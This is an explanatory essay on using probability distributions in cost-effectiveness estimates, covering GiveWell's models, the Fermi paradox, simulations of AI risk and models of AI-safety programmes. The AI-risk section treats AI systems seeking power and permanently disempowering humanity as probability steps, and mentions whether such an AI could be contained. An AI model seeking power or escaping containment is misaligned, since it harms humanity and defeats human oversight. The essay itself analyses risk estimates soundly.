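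Ranking programmes by a low percentile can also lead to the wrong choice. The corrected estimate of 10x has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so its 20th percentile is 7x. A funder who used that percentile would choose a programme known to be worth exactly 9x over this one, and would do less good on average.

In *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, Tanae Rao applied a Bayesian correction to the results in the table, using a bell-curve prior with a mean of 10 doublings per $1,000 and a standard deviation of 5. New Incentives fell from second place to fourth. It would have stayed second if the standard deviations of the estimates had been an eighth as large. An analyst who gives ranges to only a few inputs may therefore correct too little, and may also penalise a charity merely because its uncertainties are easy to measure.

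Rao's prior was probably too strict. The simulated mean for the charity Helen Keller is ten standard deviations above the prior mean, which is practically impossible under a bell curve, so the correction discounts most of the charity's apparent advantage as error. Rao chose the bell curve for convenience, doubted that it was suitable, and later added a note withdrawing support for some of the post's arguments.

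How serious the curse is depends partly on the shape of the prior. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* argued that the curse does little harm if the funder only needs to rank programmes correctly and the true values have a thicker tail than the errors. The best programmes are then so far ahead that errors rarely keep them from the top of the ranking. But a funder with a fixed bar also needs to know how good each programme is. It is also uncertain whether the true values have the thicker tail, because a model that multiplies many guesses can produce large errors as easily as large true values.

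Choosing a prior is the main practical difficulty. Chris Smith was responsible for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models before he wrote *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. He considers the curse a serious problem but thinks Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic in practice.

### GiveWell's reply

GiveWell answered its critics in December 2023 with *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, written by the researcher Adam Salisbury. GiveWell agreed that taking noisy data at face value would be a serious mistake, but argued that it mostly avoids this by adjusting the inputs. For example, a trial found that deworming children raised their annual incomes as adults by 10 percent. No other study has replicated this, and the effect on schooling seems too small to explain it, so GiveWell reduces the figure by 87 percent, to 1.3 percent. It leaves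 the results for seasonal malaria drugs almost unchanged because the trials were consistent and well run.

GiveWell wants each input to be the mean of what its staff believe after weighing all the evidence. If the inputs are such means, using the 20th percentile of the output would correct for the same uncertainty twice. In the example above, the two programmes are worth 10x and 6.5x after the Bayesian correction. Their 20th percentiles are 7x and 2.5x, so using those instead would penalise the more uncertain programme again.

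GiveWell could instead enter the raw data, run the simulation, and shrink only the final result towards a prior. It rejected this method because its staff find it easier to judge whether an effect of deworming on income is plausible than whether a cost-effectiveness figure for a whole deworming programme is. The method would also leave them without a stated best guess for the income effect and make mistakes in individual inputs harder to notice.

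This is a good answer to the percentile rule, but it depends on GiveWell making the adjustments well. The reply describes two failures. GiveWell had averaged noisy tests of mosquitoes' insecticide resistance by country, so it reduced the estimated effect of nets by 59 percent in Chad but only 14 percent in neighbouring Nigeria. Its data also implied that rotavirus causes 2 percent of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36 percent in Bauchi, Nigeria. Yet in an Indian trial, the rotavirus vaccine had prevented about half of severe cases. The adjustments are themselves estimates, so some of the optimizer's curse will remain. GiveWell acknowledged that it cannot test whether they improve accuracy, because it rarely learns the true values.

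GiveWell also preferred to keep its spreadsheets because donors, staff and outside experts can check them without knowing how to program. It pointed out that simulation cannot address structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a model includes the right factors and the right links between them. If a model omits an important benefit, both the point estimate and the distribution will be misleading. GiveWell therefore also asks whether experts support a programme and whether the charity has a good record. It still considers its cost-effectiveness estimates the most important single perspective.

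GiveWell made some concessions to its critics, promising to publish 25th and 75th percentiles for important inputs and to run simple Monte Carlo simulations for its top charities. The ranges would make its uncertainty clearer to readers, show which inputs needed more research, and prompt staff to check whether their best guesses were really means. GiveWell did not expect the ranges to change many grants, because it would continue to rank programmes by its best estimates.

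As an illustration, it published a simplified model of a bed-net campaign in Uganda. The best estimate was 18x, and the simulation gave a 25th percentile of 7x and a 75th percentile of 27x. Haber's 20th percentile would be below 7x. The two percentiles are not enough to tell whether 18x is the mean, because the mean also depends on the shape of the distribution. With these percentiles, a normal distribution has a mean of 17x and a lognormal distribution has a mean of about 23x.

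### What GiveWell has published since

GiveWell did not publish the simulated ranges as planned. An EA Forum user pointed out in 2024 that GiveWell had made more than $400 million in grants since announcing the contest winners, but its website did not seem to have any analysis that combined the uncertainty in all the inputs. Alex Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, replied, "We haven't added that yet, and we should." He explained that the full analyses had run into problems and GiveWell had prioritized updating its reports. He promised to add an overall range to the reports on top charities, but confirmed that GiveWell would not base its decisions on it.

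GiveWell's current bed-net report, *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023, last updated April 2024), still gives no overall range for cost-effectiveness. It gives percentiles for nine inputs, based on the staff's subjective judgement, and shows what each would imply for the cost-effectiveness of nets in Uganda. These are the five main inputs.

| Input | Best guess | 25th to 75th percentile | Implied cost-effectiveness |
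|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly malaria mortality among children without nets | 0.64% | 0.3% to 0.9% | 8x to 21x |
| Adjustment for money that other funders would have spent on nets | −32% | −58% to −14% | 10x to 20x |
| Cost per additional child under a net | $22.15 | $19 to $30 | 18x to 11x |
| Years of protection per net | 2 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 12x to 18x |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 51% | 45% to 58% | 14x to 17x |
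| Final estimate | 15.5x | none | none |

GiveWell varies these inputs one at a time. Its spreadsheet has a sensitivity sheet where a small program sets an input to its 25th or 75th percentile and records the result. The figures are consistent with this, since the estimate falls from 15.5x to about 12x if nets last 1.5 years instead of 2 and nothing else changes.

Each range in the table is narrower than the uncertainty in the final estimate. The widest is for malaria mortality, where the upper figure is about 2.6 times the lower. If all nine inputs are independent and roughly lognormal, the 75th percentile of the final estimate is about four times the 25th, close to the ratio in the earlier simulation. Malaria mortality would account for about 45 percent of the variance (on a logarithmic scale), and the behaviour of other funders for nearly a quarter. The report gives no range for the value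 of preventing a child's death relative to increasing incomes, although Bates had found that moral judgements like this could change which charity ranked first.

GiveWell has also looked for errors by assigning staff to criticise its work. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* reports that GiveWell's assumptions about insecticide resistance and the durability of nets were out of date, and that its models treated indirect deaths inconsistently. For each death prevented directly, the models for nets and seasonal malaria drugs added 0.75 deaths prevented indirectly, while those for water chlorination added more than two. Simulating each model separately would not have revealed this discrepancy.

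GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2025), published in December, explains a $96 million grant for nets in four African countries. It describes important doubts in words. For example, GiveWell is "moderately uncertain" about the long-term effect on other funders, and it acknowledges a significant "research debt" on nets. GiveWell still uses best estimates to guide its grants. In 2025, it generally considered programmes that it estimated to be worth at least 8x its benchmark, and it estimated an average of 16x for the money it granted.

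## Distributions in estimates of AI risk and AI-safety work

Simulation changed GiveWell's average results by at most 14 percent, partly because most of the inputs had fairly narrow ranges. Estimates of AI risk, by contrast, depend on probabilities that informed people can disagree about by a factor of ten or more. Bates analyzed these estimates with a method from a paper about alien life, where replacing point estimates with distributions changed the conclusion.

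### The Fermi paradox

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, with so many stars in the galaxy, nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Most use a single number for each factor, and many conclude that there should be a large number of civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the apparent paradox comes from using single numbers.

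"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example that multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, independently of the others. A point estimate of 0.1 for each gives one chance in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain 100 civilisations on average. If that rate were certain, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21 percent of the time.

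The point estimates gave the right expected number of civilisations. Because the factors are independent and each has a mean of 0.1, the simulated galaxies also contain 100 civilisations on average, though the median is about 9. The mistake is to calculate the chance of no civilisations from that average alone. If N is the expected number of civilisations at a given rate, the chance that there are none is about e⁻ᴺ. Because this function is curved, its value at the average N differs from its average over all possible values of N. The value at N = 100 is practically zero, but the average is 21 percent, because a few low factors are enough to bring N below 1.

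For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues used two methods. In the first, they drew each factor at random from its published estimates, so one researcher's figure for star formation might be combined with another's for the origin of life. This gave N a mean of 53 million, but a 30 percent chance of being below 1. In the second, they chose a distribution for each factor themselves, which gave N a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32 and a 52 percent chance of being below 1.

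The second result rests mainly on one input, the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet. This rate has a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, to reflect how little anyone knows about the chemistry. Even with every other factor fixed at its most optimistic published value, 41 percent of cases had N below 1. Someone who thinks the origin of life is much better understood could reject the conclusion without disputing the method.

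### Bates's simulation of AI risk

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI. It estimated a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and said an estimate of, for example, 3 percent would make it rethink its plans. Bates entered the contest with *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which applied the first of the two methods to a chain of probabilities from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

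Carlsmith's 2021 report divides the risk into six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that can plan and act.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems, which do what their designers intend, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways.
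5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.
6. This is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gave a risk of about 5 percent by 2070, which he later raised to about 10 percent.

To adapt the chain to the Future Fund's question, Bates assumed that AGI would be built and added a step to exclude disasters that people deliberately cause with AI. He then put six questions to 42 readers of LessWrong, the EA Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. The average answers ranged from 57.0 percent, for the chance that an AI with some power would go on to disempower humanity, to 97.2 percent, for the chance of strong incentives to build AGI. The product of the six averages was 18.7 percent.

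Bates simulated 5,000 worlds. For each one, he randomly picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the answers. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent had a risk of 50 percent or more. He gave 1.6 percent as the best single estimate, less than a tenth of the 18.7 percent that comes from multiplying the average answers.

Bates explained the gap by noting that low answers affect the product of a chain of probabilities more than high ones do. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent give about 1.3 percent, and even a sixth answer of 100 percent can't raise that. This explains well why the typical simulated risk is low, but it doesn't explain a fall in the average, because the mean of a product of independent draws equals the product of their means.

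### The dispute over averages

The 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, Bates converted each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds, and converted the result back to a probability. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 results is 9.65 percent. He had also used the geometric mean of odds to average the answers that produced the 18.7 percent. In replies to comments, he calculated several of the other combinations, which show what caused the gap.

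| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers to each question, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Multiply randomly combined answers, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

With ordinary averages, the simulation gives the same answer as multiplying single numbers, apart from a small difference that Bates attributed to missing answers. With geometric means of odds, averaging before multiplying gives a very different result from averaging afterwards, because this kind of average is pulled towards whichever extreme is closer. For example, answers of 50, 99 and 99.99 percent have an ordinary average of 83 percent but a geometric mean of odds of 99 percent. Many respondents gave answers near 100 percent for individual steps, which raised the first figure in the right-hand column, while many of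 the simulated products were close to zero, which lowered the second.

A funder deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk needs the ordinary average. If a coin toss will decide whether the risk is 3 or 33 percent, the risk before the toss is 18 percent. One commenter noted that 7.6 percent of Bates's worlds had a risk above 35 percent. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the total, so the overall risk can't be 1.6 percent.

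Another commenter showed how using the wrong average could cost money. Suppose a player wins only if two coins both land heads. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2 or 98 percent of the time, with each equally likely. The probability of winning is either 1 or 49 percent, and the ordinary average is 25 percent. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 9 percent, which makes the bet appear to lose $11 on average.

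Bates chose the geometric mean of odds because forecasters often use it to combine several people's predictions of the same event. A commenter cited two large comparisons in which it did better than the ordinary average. But Jaime Sevilla, the forecaster who had made the case for it, recommended the ordinary average for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Bates described his 5,000 results as possible worlds, only one of which is real, so by that advice he should have used the ordinary average. He replied that he had only a weak preference between the two and that his main point was the shape of the distribution.

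The low figure was also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10 percent of answers to each question, the estimate rose from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent.

### Correlated answers and necessary steps

Bates's simulation combines answers at random, which assumes that a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their other answers. Suppose one respondent gives 10 percent for every step and another gives 99 percent. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If the simulation picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the mean answer is 54.5 percent per step and the mean risk falls to 2.6 percent. Most of the simulated worlds then contain a combination of answers that neither person gave.

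In the survey, keeping each respondent's answers together gives an average of 17.3 percent, while mixing them gives 9.65 percent (see the table's left-hand column). Bates found more correlation between answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about how hard alignment is, and accepted that his method might have roughly halved the result. He did not think this was enough to overturn a conclusion about orders of magnitude. However, the higher average is slightly above the Future Fund's own 15 percent.

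It is also doubtful whether respondents believed the product of their own answers. Bates asked them for the overall risk directly, and the geometric mean of odds for those estimates was 23.2 percent, ten times the 2.3 percent that their answers to the six questions imply. Some may have thought too little about the overall figure. Others may have failed to treat each step as conditional on the earlier ones, or chosen moderate probabilities for the steps because higher ones felt overconfident, and small errors in each step compound when the probabilities are multiplied.

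The most basic objection is that the chain treats every step as necessary for catastrophe. Nate Soares, an AI-safety researcher, had argued that catastrophe might instead be the default, with several things having to go right to prevent it. If six steps each have a 50 percent chance, the risk is 1.6 percent when catastrophe requires all six and 98.4 percent when survival requires all six. Putting distributions around the six probabilities would not show which structure is right.

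Some of the steps may not be necessary. One commenter argued that researchers would build AGI out of curiosity even without strong incentives, and that some of them would build misaligned systems even if alignment were easy. Bates tested a shorter chain with four steps and found fewer worlds with very low risk but almost the same geometric mean. The result therefore did not depend on having exactly six steps, but he still assumed that every step in the shorter chain was necessary. He replied to critics that anyone who preferred a different structure should publish a model of it with probabilities.

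### Planning for different worlds

Bates's better argument for distributions is that a high-risk world and a low-risk one call for different strategies. He compared the problem to a house with a 10 percent yearly chance of fire. If the owner learns that the chance is 50 percent for houses wired by one electrician and 1 percent for all others, it makes sense to find out who did the wiring. An owner with a safe house can then save money on insurance, and one with a dangerous house can replace the wiring or sell. Similarly, Bates argued, if AI risk might be very low or very high, research to find out which could be worth more than a strategy designed for the average. In his simulation, the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

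This is the value of information again, and it depends on research being able to narrow the distribution. A 10 percent risk could be an even chance of 9.9 or 10.1 percent, an even chance of 1 or 19 percent, or a 10 percent chance of 99.1 percent and a 90 percent chance of 0.1 percent. The average is the same in all three, but finding out the true risk is worth far more in the last. Bates's distribution came from disagreements among survey respondents. Some of that disagreement may concern facts that research could settle, such as how hard alignment is, and some may concern what governments and companies will choose to do, which a funder might be able to influence. The survey results don't show how much of the disagreement is of each kind, so the finding that the risk is below 3 percent in half of the worlds is weak evidence about whether safety work is worth funding.

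Bates turned to structural uncertainty in a second essay, written for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's chain has no dates, so Bates built a model in which the outcome depends on whether an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war happens first. He kept the probability of each step fixed at its average and drew only the dates at random from his survey. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 percent to 6.7 percent.

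Here the distribution did affect the average. The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. With those point estimates, alignment is always solved after the catastrophe. But about 20 percent of the responses put alignment first, and drawing the dates at random includes some cases where it is solved in time. As in the earlier election example, the result depends on a threshold, which here is whether alignment comes before the catastrophe.

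Part of the reduction came from runs in which another disaster happened before the AI one. Bates also assumed that solving alignment would be a single event that removed the risk completely. He wanted experts to examine such assumptions as closely as they examine probabilities, and noted that his search had found only one published model structure with numbers, Carlsmith's. A project called Modeling Transformative AI Risk built a more detailed model in the Analytica software to map many more of the connections, but Bates believed the project had ended after FTX collapsed.

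### Models of AI-safety programmes

Estimating what a donation to AI safety achieves also requires estimating how much the money changes the risk. GiveWell can start its estimates for bed nets with trials that measured deaths. Nobody has observed how many AI catastrophes a fellowship or a workshop prevented, so analysts usually estimate something easier to count instead.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, counts "quality-adjusted research years" in the simulation models it commissioned in 2023. One unit is a year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resistant to inputs designed to fool them). A professor's year counts as ten units and a doctoral student's as one-tenth of a unit. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* introduces the calculation with an imaginary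 $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each student has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist, who would then spend 58 years on relevant work instead of irrelevant work. The expected gain is 1.16 research years per student, or 58 research years per million dollars.

The full models add participants' ability, the relevance of their research with and without the programme, and discounts for productivity below its peak, for people who leave the field, and for research that happens later. The table shows the estimates for four real programmes, in research years per million dollars.

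| Programme | Cost | Before the discounts | After the discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 340 | 4.7 |

For comparison, paying an unusually able scientist to work on a relevant topic for a year came to 170. The models treat costs and numbers of participants as random, but the comparison uses only the expected values. Uncertainty about attendance is small compared with uncertainty about the weights.

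For example, the center counts research as 20 percent less valuable for each year of delay, because early work can shape a young field. At that rate, one research year today is worth about six in eight years' time, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks the best work will require more advanced AI might instead count research as 20 percent more valuable for each year of delay. One research year today would then be worth 0.23 in eight years' time, a difference of a factor of about 26. The choice of discount rate can also change the ranking, since the student group comes first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

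The weights for relevance are even less certain. In its companion analysis of programmes for professionals, the center acknowledged that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change the estimated impact more than a thousandfold. It also estimated that a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, produced 150 research years, or 29,000 per million dollars. That is about half a research year for each person who attended. The model assumes that the event made attendees' later research only very slightly more relevant, but the total is large because many attendees are professors and the effect lasts for years. A reader who checked the code still found the result surprising. The center described the assumptions in the student models as "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone" and presented the results as a starting point for discussion.

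A more recent attempt used no distributions. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, compared YouTube channels by the viewing time that a dollar buys:

- quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The last three factors are judgements. Audience measures how influential the viewers are and is usually between 0.1 and 100. Fidelity compares a minute of the video with a minute of one by Robert Miles, a well-known AI-safety presenter, and is usually between 0.01 and 10. Message ranges from −1 to 1, depending on how much the evaluator agrees with the video's argument. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality.

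One creator responded that his short videos had about ten times as much viewing time as estimated, and that they had cost $8,000 instead of $24,000. With those figures, his score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch disputed the cost and put it at $26,000, counting unpaid work at the creator's usual rate. Even at that cost, the corrected viewing time would give a score of about 120. The creator also rated the quality of his longer videos at 2.7, while the original analysis had given them 0.2. A simulation would have helped only if the analysts had used ranges wide enough to include such errors.

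The two models measure research years and viewing time, not reductions in risk. Research years leave out work by politicians and lobbyists, and a critic of the YouTube rankings argued that viewing time is a poor measure if the aim is to get people to act. Converting either unit into lives saved or a lower chance of catastrophe would require at least one more input with almost no data behind it.

Stein-Perlman sees little use for distributions at this last step. He finds them natural for election results or the arrival date of advanced AI, but very hard to draw for the value a project produces. He argues that every intervention has huge random effects on the world, so the full distribution of its consequences is almost meaningless. The random effects average out to zero, and he estimates the mean of the foreseeable effects.

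The mean effect of AI-safety work can be negative, which is rarely a serious concern with bed nets. Suppose a training programme has a 55 percent chance of lowering the risk from AI by some amount and a 45 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, because some graduates go on to speed up AI development. Its expected benefit is a tenth of that amount. If the first probability is really 49 percent, the programme does harm on average. A distribution would show the possibility of harm that a single positive number would hide. But the decision depends on whether the probability of lowering the risk is above one-half, and a simulation can only reproduce the analyst's assumption about that.
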